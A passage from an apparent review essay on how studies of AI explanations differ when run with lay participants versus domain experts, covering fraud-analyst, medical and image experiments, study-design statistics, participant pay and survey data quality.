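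The model also increased agreement between the two groups. Prelaj and colleagues measured how often the specialist and the non-specialist who assessed the same patient agreed, using kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from 0.11 without the model to 0.48 with it, as we would expect if both doctors moved towards the model's advice. This is a problem for studies that report only final accuracy. If lay people and experts both mostly accept the AI's advice, their results will be similar because of the AI, and we will learn little about how either group used the explanation.

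### AI experts and everyday pictures

Some studies with "expert" participants tested people who know about AI, not about the subject of the decision. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. The 11 were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, so they were AI experts in the sense used here. The pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of animals and objects, many of them everyday ones that people recognise no better for knowing how a neural network works.

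Both lay people and AI experts were more accurate with similar pictures than with heat maps. Lay people were right 76.1% of the time when they saw three similar pictures with the predicted label, 72.6% with a Grad-CAM heat map and 72.4% with only the AI's confidence score. The AI experts averaged 76.7% with similar pictures and 68.0% with heat maps. This is only slight evidence that a ranking of explanations can transfer from lay people to AI experts, because just six experts used similar pictures and five used heat maps. No expert worked with the confidence score alone, so the effect of explanations on AI experts' accuracy is unknown.

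A second experiment, which used photographs of dogs from 120 breeds, allows a more informative comparison among lay people. Most people know far less about dog breeds than about the ordinary objects in ImageNet. Seeing similar examples raised lay people's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% on the ImageNet pictures but lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% on the dogs, even though both groups came from the same recruitment service and neither had special training.

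Nguyen and colleagues suggest why. When the AI misidentifies a dog's breed, the examples often show a breed that looks almost the same. Someone who doesn't know dogs can't tell the two apart, so the examples seem to confirm the AI's answer. With a bird or a household object, people are more likely to notice that the examples don't match.

As with the moles, the size of the harm depended on how often the AI was wrong. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the test pictures, many of which the researchers had altered to fool it. When they recalculated the results for ordinary dog photographs, with the usual proportion of errors, similar examples gave the highest accuracy of any method, 82.9%. Examples therefore helped people who knew little about dogs, as long as the AI was usually right. The study did not set out to recruit domain experts, who for this task would be dog breeders or show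 judges. The researchers note that they can't say how useful the explanations would be to someone who knows dogs well.

### What each group wants an explanation to tell them

Studies of preferences give another reason to distinguish AI experts from domain experts. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about systems that support clinical decisions. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the system's output and act on it within their existing routines, and they valued a system if it told them something new that suited the situation. The AI experts were more concerned with technical characteristics and judged systems by their performance figures. With so few participants, the interviews can't show how common these views are. But a developer who chose explanations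 for clinicians would risk giving them a lot of information they hadn't asked for.

Doctors and patients may respond similarly to some explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a science news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produces a result and how, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

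That difference is consistent with the German heart specialists' objections to medically impossible counterfactuals. Patients probably wouldn't notice that a counterfactual was impossible, and they might like being told what could have turned out differently. If so, their greater satisfaction doesn't show that counterfactuals serve them better.

### Students and professionals in other fields

Economists and political scientists have faced the same question for decades, because many of their experiments use students or members of the public to test theories about traders, executives and politicians. They have answered it partly by running the same experiment on both lay people and professionals.

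*Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (Fréchette, 2015) reviewed economics experiments that compared professionals with students. In most of them, researchers would have drawn the same conclusion about the theory from either group. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the general public. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differ, much of the gap comes from differences between the groups in characteristics such as education, rather than from elites' political knowledge.

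These findings are a reason not to assume that results from lay participants won't hold for professionals. Kertzer's point about group make-up also applies to explainable AI. Physicians differ from the public in much more than their knowledge of skin disease. For instance, they have spent longer in education and are more used to reading charts and weighing uncertain evidence. If they respond differently to an explanation, any of these differences could be the cause. Studies could check this by including lay participants with a similar level of education but no medical training, such as lawyers or engineers.

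The analogy is weaker where an explanation depends on knowledge of the subject. In a typical economics experiment, the researchers explain the rules of a game to everyone, and professionals' knowledge of their industry doesn't help them play it. In the skin study, however, a physician's knowledge might allow her to see that the AI is wrong. Many political experiments also measure opinions, such as support for a policy, where there is no correct answer for an expert to know.

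A well-known economics experiment shows how a simplified task can hide expertise. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) had construction executives and students bid for imaginary contracts whose true cost nobody knew. The lowest bid wins such an auction, and it tends to come from whoever has underestimated the cost the most, so bidders who don't allow for this lose money. The executives, who bid for contracts professionally, made this mistake just as the students did.

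In *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (1996), Dyer and Kagel later examined how the construction industry avoids these losses. They concluded that executives rely on practices and knowledge specific to their trade, which they could not use in the laboratory auction. A study comparing dermatologists and lay people on an invented disease could produce a similar result. The two groups might respond to an explanation in the same way because the dermatologists had no relevant knowledge to check it against, but respond quite differently if they were shown a photograph of a real mole.

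## Does the difference lie in the person or in the task?

A simplified task can hide expertise, as it did in the laboratory auction. Lay studies of AI explanations usually replace professionals with lay people and also simplify the task. If an explanation helps in such a study but doesn't help professionals at work, either change could be the reason. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues can separate the two causes, because both teams gave lay people and clinicians different tasks.

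Anyone planning a study needs to know whether the person or the task matters more. If the person does, researchers have to recruit professionals, however scarce they are. If the task does, giving professionals a simplified task solves little, and a lay study of a realistic task may be worth more than it seems. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that both matter, and list features of users and tasks that could explain why studies of explanations contradict each other. To find out which matters more, researchers need to hold one fixed while changing the other.

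### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two studies of online payment fraud come close to holding the person fixed, because both used the same three professional fraud analysts. They also used the same retailer and the same three explanation methods. The retailer's model scores every order for risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts mostly review the ones in between, where the model is least certain.

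Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*. The analysts judged past orders in three stages. They first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they made the order more suspicious and in green if they made it less so. The three explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) calculate each feature's contribution differently, but the researchers displayed the results in the same format.

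The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with the score and an explanation. The paper's summary says all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but its results section says the improvement was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

The participants, the orders and the model were all real, but the task differed from the analysts' job in three ways. Half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts had to approve or decline every order, whereas at work they can also escalate a suspicious one to a senior colleague. And the main measure of their decisions was accuracy, which gives a mistake on a $20 order the same weight as one on a $2,000 order.

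Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three. They used the real fraud rate, let the analysts escalate, and measured decisions by percent dollar regret, which is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. They estimated the costs from sales data and from conversations with the analysts. For an order worth *v* dollars:

- Approving a legitimate order earns 4*v*, made up of the sale itself and three times as much in the customer's later purchases.
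- Declining a legitimate order loses 0.8*v* on average. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5*v*) and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.1 × 3*v*).
- Approving a fraudulent order costs 3*v*, which covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- Declining a fraudulent order earns and costs nothing.

This gives the formula:

percent dollar regret = 100 × (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

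Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, three of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400, or $6,800. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses $900, a regret of 13.2%. An analyst who stops two of the frauds and wrongly declines four legitimate orders is right only 75% of the time but is better for the retailer, losing $620, a regret of 9.1%.

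An escalated order counts as a correct decision that takes ten extra minutes. The last three columns of the table come from the second experiment, and lower regret is better.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per order | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
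| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Details, score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

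In the second experiment, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It hardly changed their regret, because it mostly kept them from declining legitimate orders, which is the cheaper mistake. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate with any of the three methods, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per order. The researchers recalculated regret with a range of other cost estimates and still found no significant differences.

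The last two rows are placebo conditions. For one, the researchers picked features at random from those available to the model. For the other, they used facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address or whether the price contained a 4. If real explanations had beaten the score alone, the placebos would have shown whether the content of the explanations helped or whether any list of reasons makes people check more carefully. The analysts decided about as well with the irrelevant facts as with the model's actual reasons, but they saw the placebos last and may have learned to ignore the explanations by then.

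The evidence that the realistic task removed the benefit of explanations is weaker than it looks. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 7.3 points over the score alone in the first experiment and lowered it by 0.2 in the second. If we treat every decision as independent, the difference between those two effects has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The effect of the score changed much more clearly, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment to raising it by 5.6 in the second. Explanations looked useful in the first experiment because they seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost to the score.

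The higher share of fraud in the first experiment doesn't explain this by arithmetic alone. If 15% of the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts had judged the same proportions of fraudulent and legitimate orders correctly, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. This is the same pattern as before. So unless the difference is due to chance, the analysts responded to the score differently the second time.

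Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud judge badly when half of the orders are fraudulent. That is plausible, but the second experiment also let the analysts escalate orders and used 500 orders per condition instead of 200 or 300, and the analysts had already worked with these explanations once. Because all of this changed together, nobody can say which change mattered.

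The two experiments show that expert participants alone don't make a study realistic. A retailer that had read only about the first might have hidden the score from its analysts, or paid to add explanations to it. After reading about the second, it would show the score without explanations.

Even the second experiment differed from the analysts' usual work. One analyst found it less stressful because there were fewer orders to get through. At work, analysts also get feedback on their mistakes, and their managers set priorities that change at busy times such as Black Friday. Some seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have at work, which may account for part of the delay.

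### The same public on two tasks

Buçinca and colleagues instead studied only members of the public and changed the task more drastically. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed them 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it got a quarter of them wrong.

In a proxy task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Another 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

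The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who got explanations saw each kind for half of the meals.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
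| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

Someone who ran only the proxy task would conclude that the two explanations work equally well and that people prefer the one showing similar meals. But the people who made the decisions preferred the list of ingredients, even though it left them much more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The proxy task also couldn't have shown that explanations improved decisions. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation.

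Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People who have to predict what the AI will do must study the explanation because they have little else to go on, while people making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. They may be more inclined to skip it when using the explanation takes effort.

A third, smaller study supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as the people predicting the AI had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention. If so, think-aloud studies of experts, such as the mushroom study, may make explanations look more influential than they are in ordinary work.

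This is good evidence that a change of task can change the result without any change in expertise, but it has limits. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and paid one $2 and the other $5, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The preferences reversed, but the accuracy results did not. Accuracy did not differ in the proxy task, and it differed in the decision task only when the AI was wrong. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

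*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) concedes that prediction tasks don't necessarily show how well people and AI will perform together. It defends them as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI's decisions in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their own decisions in practice. This argument is reasonable for explanations meant to convey the model's rule. It is less convincing for explanations that also provide evidence about the case, such as the past loans in the bank example, which could help a loan officer without making the model more predictable.

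### Changing what people know without recruiting experts

Researchers can also keep the participants and the task the same and change how well the participants know the material. Ford and Keane did this with handwriting in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*. Their 96 participants were native English speakers in the US, the UK and Ireland. Each judged whether a neural network had correctly identified handwritten digits in two consecutive sets. One set used the familiar digits 0 to 9, and the other used the digits of Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. Before each set, participants saw a standard version of each digit with its name. Every classification came with three similar examples from the network's training data.

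Participants accepted nearly all of the network's correct classifications of familiar digits and 90% of those of Kannada digits. The gap was much wider when the network was wrong. They spotted 77% of its errors with familiar digits but only 43% with Kannada. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so rushing doesn't explain why they missed more of the Kannada errors.

Ford and Keane argue that a reader familiar with a set of digits knows how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. English readers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom, but they don't know which loops matter in Kannada. A dermatologist has similar knowledge about moles.

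The same people judged both scripts, so the gap can't be explained by differences in education, age or experience with AI, which can complicate comparisons between doctors and the public. However, every participant saw explanations, so the study measured how familiarity affects people's judgment of an AI that explains itself. It did not test whether familiarity changes the effect of explanations. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in Kannada, but only a comparison with a group that saw no examples could have shown that.

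The Kannada errors may instead have been harder to see. The researchers matched the two sets on a measure of visual similarity, but testing people who read Kannada digits would have been a better check. If they also missed more than half of the errors, unfamiliarity would not be the explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati included the missing baseline in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The baseline group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

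Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The first row of the table gives their accuracy when they saw only the answer. The other rows give the explanation effect, in percentage points.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
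| Nothing (accuracy) | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full reasoning text | −16.4 | +14.3 | +12.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | −0.8 | +4.4 | +10.3 |
| Argument for the answer | −3.1 | +13.6 | +4.5 |
| Arguments for and against | −18.5 | +16.6 | +10.0 |

People who knew the solution to a question did best with the answer alone, but every kind of explanation raised accuracy on the other questions. The expertise reversal effect would predict this pattern. An overall average can therefore be badly misleading. Explanations that argued both sides were among the best overall but had the worst result among people who knew the subject matter of the question.

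The individual figures are rough, because each condition had only about 200 judgements, split among three levels of familiarity. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and the questions they claimed to know were probably easier. Only people who claimed to know the solution had to give their own answer before seeing the model's. Committing to an answer may change how people use an explanation, so even here the task varied slightly with participants' knowledge. Asking everyone to answer first would have removed this difference.

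Researchers can keep expertise out of a study by choosing a subject that almost nobody knows. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) asked people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits, partly because most participants would know similarly little about the subject. This makes explanations easier to compare, but does not show whether the results would hold for a pensions adviser. Researchers could also assign expertise at random by teaching the subject to half of the participants. This could be done with an hour's practice in Kannada digits, for instance, but not with a medical degree.

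### What familiarity leaves out

Familiarity with the material, like professional expertise, gives people their own view to compare with the AI's. If explanations affect people differently when the material is familiar, there is reason to expect them to affect professionals and lay people differently too.

But professionals know more than how to recognise the right answer. The fraud analysts build a picture of each customer from the addresses, the purchase and the card's history. They know roughly how common fraud is and which mistakes cost the most. They also have habits for getting through a long queue, and when explanations didn't make sense, one analyst stopped using them. A person who can read a 3 has no comparable routine that an explanation must fit into.

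Like the mushroom experts, professionals may notice that something is wrong with the problem itself. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, people worked on data-science tasks with AI agents. Two of the eight experts, but none of the novices, realised that the model they had built was circular, as when a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. However, three of the experts scored zero for understanding their own work, and the experts who understood little had mostly left the work to the AI.

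Experiments with familiar and unfamiliar material are therefore best for testing whether prior knowledge changes the effect of an explanation, but they can't show what the effect will be in a particular job.

### Separating person and task with four groups

To separate the two causes fully, researchers have to test lay people and experts on both a simple task and the real one, with and without the explanation. This gives four explanation effects. The figures below are invented and show each effect as the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

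| | Simple task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | +8 | +6 |
| Experts | +7 | −1 |

The usual comparison sets lay people on the simple task against experts on the real one. Here the explanation effect falls from +8 to −1, a drop of nine points, and many readers would put it down to expertise. The full table allows three more precise comparisons:

- The **person effect** is the difference between experts and lay people on the same task. It is −1 on the simple task (7 − 8) and −7 on the real one (−1 − 6).
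- The **task effect** is the difference between the real task and the simple one for the same people. It is −2 for lay people (6 − 8) and −8 for experts (−1 − 7).
- The **interaction** is the task effect for experts minus the task effect for lay people, which is −6 (−8 − −2).

If the effects of person and task were independent, the result for experts on the real task would be +5, which is +8 minus one point for the person and two for the task. The actual result is −1, and the six-point difference is the interaction. It appears only when experts do the real task, perhaps because only that task contains the evidence that experts know how to use. On the simple task, they need the explanation almost as much as everyone else does. With results like these, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the task matters more.

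An interaction is hard to measure precisely because it combines the results of all eight groups, including their errors. If the accuracy of each group has a standard error of two points, the standard error is about 2.8 points for each explanation effect and about 5.7 for the interaction. A true interaction of six points could easily be missed.

Researchers often can't fill the cell for lay people on the real task. Privacy rules may prevent them from showing real card records to the public, and no hospital would let untrained people decide on treatment. Even with old, anonymous cases, lay people may only be able to guess, for example at what an electrocardiogram shows. An explanation will then either leave them guessing or lead them to copy the AI, and in both cases researchers learn little about how lay people use explanations. The cell is easiest to fill when the public does the task in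 real life, as with the meals or a phone app for moles.

Without that cell, researchers can't calculate the interaction, but they can still learn a good deal by giving experts the simple task as well as the real one. In the invented example, they would have +8 for lay people and +7 for experts on the simple task, and −1 for experts on the real one. They would know that expertise made almost no difference on the simple task and that experts responded very differently to the real one, but not whether lay people would have done the same. The simple task is usually short, so adding it takes little extra time once the experts have agreed to take part.

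## How many lay participants are worth one expert?

Few teams can find enough experts to fill every group in a full comparison of person and task, so they usually have to choose between a handful of experts and several hundred lay people. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much a heat map changes its dermatologists' accuracy. A study of a few dermatologists would estimate this effect imprecisely, while a large lay study would give a precise estimate of the effect on lay people, which may be different. If we are willing to guess how differently the two groups respond, we can use simple statistics to work out which estimate will probably be closer to the true effect on dermatologists.

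### Noise and bias

In either study, half the participants see only the AI's prediction and the other half also see the heat map. Each half has *n* people, and *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy scores within each half, a measure of how much those people differ. The estimated effect is the difference between the two average scores, and its variance is 2*s*²/*n*. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far off the estimate will be by chance.

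The lay study has another source of error, *b*, which is the difference between the effect on lay people and the effect on experts. As estimates of the effect on experts, the studies have these expected squared errors:

- Expert study: 2*s*²/*n*
- Lay study: 2*s*²/*n* + *b*²

Recruiting more lay people shrinks 2*s*²/*n* but does nothing to *b*².

Suppose *s* is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. This is slightly optimistic, since Xu and colleagues' standard errors imply a spread of 17 to 20 points among lay people and about 17 among physicians. The standard error is then 5.5 points with 15 experts per group and 1.2 points with 300 lay people per group. The lay study has the smaller expected squared error if *b* is below about 5.3 points in either direction.

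The number of lay participants worth one expert is therefore not fixed. The table shows how many experts per group would give an equally good estimate for different values of *b*.

| Difference between the two effects (*b*) | Experts per group worth 300 lay people per group | Experts per group worth unlimited lay people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 300 | Unlimited |
| 2 points | 82 | 113 |
| 3 points | 43 | 50 |
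| 5 points | 17 | 18 |
| 10 points | 4.4 | 4.5 |

If lay people and experts respond to the heat map in the same way, one lay person is worth one expert. If its effects on them differ by 5 points, it takes about 18 lay people to match one expert, and increasing the number of lay people per group from 300 to a million is worth only one more expert per group.

A team that can run both studies will usually get a more accurate estimate by combining their results. Suppose past research suggests that *b* is typically about 5 points but could be positive or negative. The typical error is 5.1 points for the lay study and 5.5 for the expert study. Averaging the two results with roughly equal weight reduces it to 3.8 points.

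A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 15 points for the expert study and 3.4 for the lay one. Explanations rarely change experts' accuracy by 15 points, so an expert study this small will usually miss a real improvement. Any effect it does find will probably be exaggerated, because only an estimate of about 11 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant gain will be at least double that.

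### A precise answer with the wrong sign

Now suppose that the heat map lowers dermatologists' accuracy by 3 points but raises lay people's by 6, so that *b* is 9. A lay study with 300 people per group would typically report a gain of 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 8.4. Nearly every such study would find a significant benefit, and a hospital that relied on one would buy a tool that makes its dermatologists less accurate. A larger sample would make the hospital more confident in the tool, because the interval would narrow around a gain of 6 points, not the dermatologists' loss of 3.

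The expert study's estimate would also be unreliable, with the wrong sign about 29% of the time. But its confidence interval would be more than 20 points wide, so the hospital could see that the question was still open. The hospital could not see this from the lay study's interval, because that interval covers only chance variation among lay people.

### Measuring the difference between groups

A team could try to measure *b* by testing both lay participants and experts. The variance of the measured difference is the sum of the two studies' variances, which gives a standard error of 5.6 points in the example. Almost all of that variance comes from the expert study. Raising the lay sample from 300 to 3,000 per group would lower the standard error only to 5.5 points, while adding 15 experts per group would lower it to 4.1. With the original samples, the team could reliably detect a difference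 only if it were at least about 16 points.

Measuring *b* this way does not make the lay result more useful for estimating the effect on experts, because subtracting the measured difference from the lay estimate gives back the expert estimate.

Earlier comparisons do not yet help much in estimating *b*. The chest X-ray experiment described above is compatible with a difference anywhere from about −5 to +9 points, and both of its groups were doctors. Researchers therefore have to judge *b* partly from the task. It is probably small if participants only read values off a chart, and could be large if experts can check the explanation against their own evidence.

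### Many cases from a few experts

Researchers who can't find more experts often ask each one to judge more cases. Suppose each of *J* experts judges *m* cases with the explanation and *m* without it. Chance affects each expert's result, because some cases are harder than others and people make occasional slips. If *w* is the standard deviation of scores on single cases, this adds 2*w*²/*m* to the variance of one expert's measured effect. Experts also differ in how much the explanation really helps them. If *t* is the standard deviation of those true effects, the variance of the average is:

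variance = (2*w*²/*m* + *t*²)/*J*

More cases reduce the first term in the brackets but not the second. Only more experts reduce both.

This design still needs far fewer experts than one that shows each person a single condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the two-group design above needs about 282 experts, 141 per group. The next table shows how many experts are needed if each works in both conditions. It assumes that experts judge about 80% of cases correctly, which makes *w* about 0.4, and that *t* is 10 points. The value of *t* is a guess, since few studies have enough experts to measure it.

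| Cases per expert in each condition | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 199 |
| 20 | 82 |
| 100 | 42 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

The first extra cases reduce the number of experts needed much more than later ones do. Going from 6 to 20 cases reduces it by 117, while going from 20 to 100 reduces it by another 40 and requires 160 more judgements from each remaining expert. Long sessions also tire people, and they may learn to use or ignore the explanations as they go.

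The study of three fraud analysts shows the limits of this approach. Amarasinghe and colleagues had too few analysts to assign different people to different conditions, so they randomly assigned the orders instead. Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders, so each analyst judged nearly 1,200, or about 167 per condition.

With those numbers and the analysts' accuracy, the standard error for the effect of one kind of explanation on these three people is only about 2.4 points. But if *t* is 10 points, the standard error for fraud analysts in general is about 6.3 points, and even an unlimited number of orders would reduce it only to 5.8. Splitting the same 500 orders per condition among twelve analysts would have reduced it to 3.8.

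Three people also give a very poor estimate of how much analysts vary, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors (about 27 points) in each direction instead of the usual two. Amarasinghe and colleagues fitted statistical models that allowed for differences in the analysts' performance, which makes the comparison between conditions fairer but does not show how a fourth analyst would respond. The retailer can therefore learn much more about whether the explanations help its own three analysts than a bank with a different team can learn about whether they would help its own.

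### Pay and recruitment

Lay participants usually earn a few dollars. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Payments in these studies included flat fees of $2 and $2.50, $12 an hour, and £3.75 per task, which worked out at £7.09 an hour. Most researchers didn't explain how they had chosen the amount. A few cited the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendation.

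At $12 an hour, a half-hour study with 600 lay people costs $3,600 before platform fees. The same money would pay 30 dermatologists $120 each, which is 20 times the lay rate. The two studies in the worked example could therefore cost the same, and finding the dermatologists may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

The skin study gives a rough idea of how much slower recruiting professionals is. Xu and colleagues recruited their 623 lay people through Prolific and Facebook groups in six weeks, or about 100 a week. They needed 12 weeks to find 153 physicians, about 13 a week, even though they used local networks at Boston Medical Center and Stanford as well as four online platforms.

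Large expert samples are possible when the profession is large. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they used a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In the example above, a sample of that size split into two equal groups would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as small as the lay study's.

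Many expert studies are far smaller. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, three dermatologists each reviewed one report on the whole system and five on individual lesions. Their ratings and comments may reveal faults in the reports, but three people and five lesions are too few to show whether the reports improve diagnosis.

Pay also affects how participants behave. A crowd worker on a flat fee loses nothing by accepting every label and finishing early. Kaur and colleagues warn that money may replace the stakes of the decision as the participant's main motive. Of the 97 studies, 47 offered a bonus on top of base pay. In one, participants received $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. A bonus for each correct answer gives people a reason to concentrate but, like plain accuracy, counts all mistakes equally. Researchers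 could instead deduct more from the bonus for a missed melanoma than for an unnecessary biopsy.

### Careless participants and answers written by AI

Some online participants don't read what is on the screen. Xu and colleagues put attention checks in the middle of their studies and removed anyone who averaged less than ten seconds or more than five minutes per image. Checks like these matter because careless answers add noise and also shrink the measured effect, which changes *b* in the terms used above. If 16% of participants answer at random, an explanation effect of 8 points shrinks to 6.7. A larger sample from the same source doesn't correct this, because the same share of the new participants will be careless.

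Researchers also can no longer assume that a sensible answer to an online survey came from a human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as coherently and plausibly as a person.

The best available figures on how often this happens are fairly reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 on a comparison of 13 sources of online participants. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the sources contained text that a person probably didn't write. For the other source, Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests that they came from scripted bots rather than chatbots.

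Prolific, which has a financial stake in the result, funded this research and built the detection tool. Westwood declined to take part in the study and pointed out that outside researchers can't check the tool. In Prolific's own test, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and an agent designed to avoid detection might be harder to catch. The participants had high approval ratings from earlier work, so samples without that filter may be worse.

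Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood and others have overstated the threat and confused several distinct risks. Their reply is not independent support for the Prolific study, because Andrew Gordon of Prolific was the lead author of that study and co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild has previously advised the company.

Attention checks offer little protection against chatbots. When Gordon's team had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots scored better than people on nearly all of its quality measures, so a filter that removes careless people would keep them. If chatbots took part in a study of explanations, the measured effect would partly reflect how a language model responds to a heat map. The Mechanical Turk experiments on apartment prices and meals took place before ChatGPT was available, so chatbots like these can't explain their results, though scripted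 bots could have taken part.

Gordon considers poor answers from real people the biggest problem in online research. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the Prolific study, agrees that human fraud is a bigger problem than chatbots, partly because people have an incentive to join surveys they don't qualify for. This should concern anyone who recruits professionals online, since a study that pays physicians 20 times the usual rate gives other people an incentive to pose as physicians.

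### Trainees instead of professionals

Trainees know more than the public and are easier to recruit than qualified professionals. Xu and colleagues recruited 320 medical students for the same task as the physicians, more than twice the number of physicians. If the effect on students differed from the effect on physicians by 3 points, studying 160 students per group would estimate the effect on physicians about as accurately as studying 38 physicians per group. A team that could recruit only 15 physicians per group would therefore get a more accurate estimate from the students.

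Trainees may be closer to professionals than the public is. According to Columbia DBMI, the persuasive effect of fluent explanations fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training. But how large a gap remains between trainees and professionals is very uncertain, and the comparison of students with physicians described above measured deference rather than the explanation effect. A trainee study is safest when the researchers also test a few professionals and look for obvious differences, such as a fault that every professional notices and no student does.

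Students recruited only because they are available aren't trainees in this sense. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used 28 student volunteers who were generally interested in AI research, most of whom used language models frequently in their work. They were a reasonable choice for a study about predicting a language model's answers, but they would be a poor substitute for doctors or patients.

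### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Another approach is to collect experts' knowledge once and reuse it. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) do this for written explanations in seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. They worked with ten experts to list what matters in each task. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that people over 65 deteriorate faster and are more likely to die.

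A language model then scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the case data don't support or that don't explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to and gives each group 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
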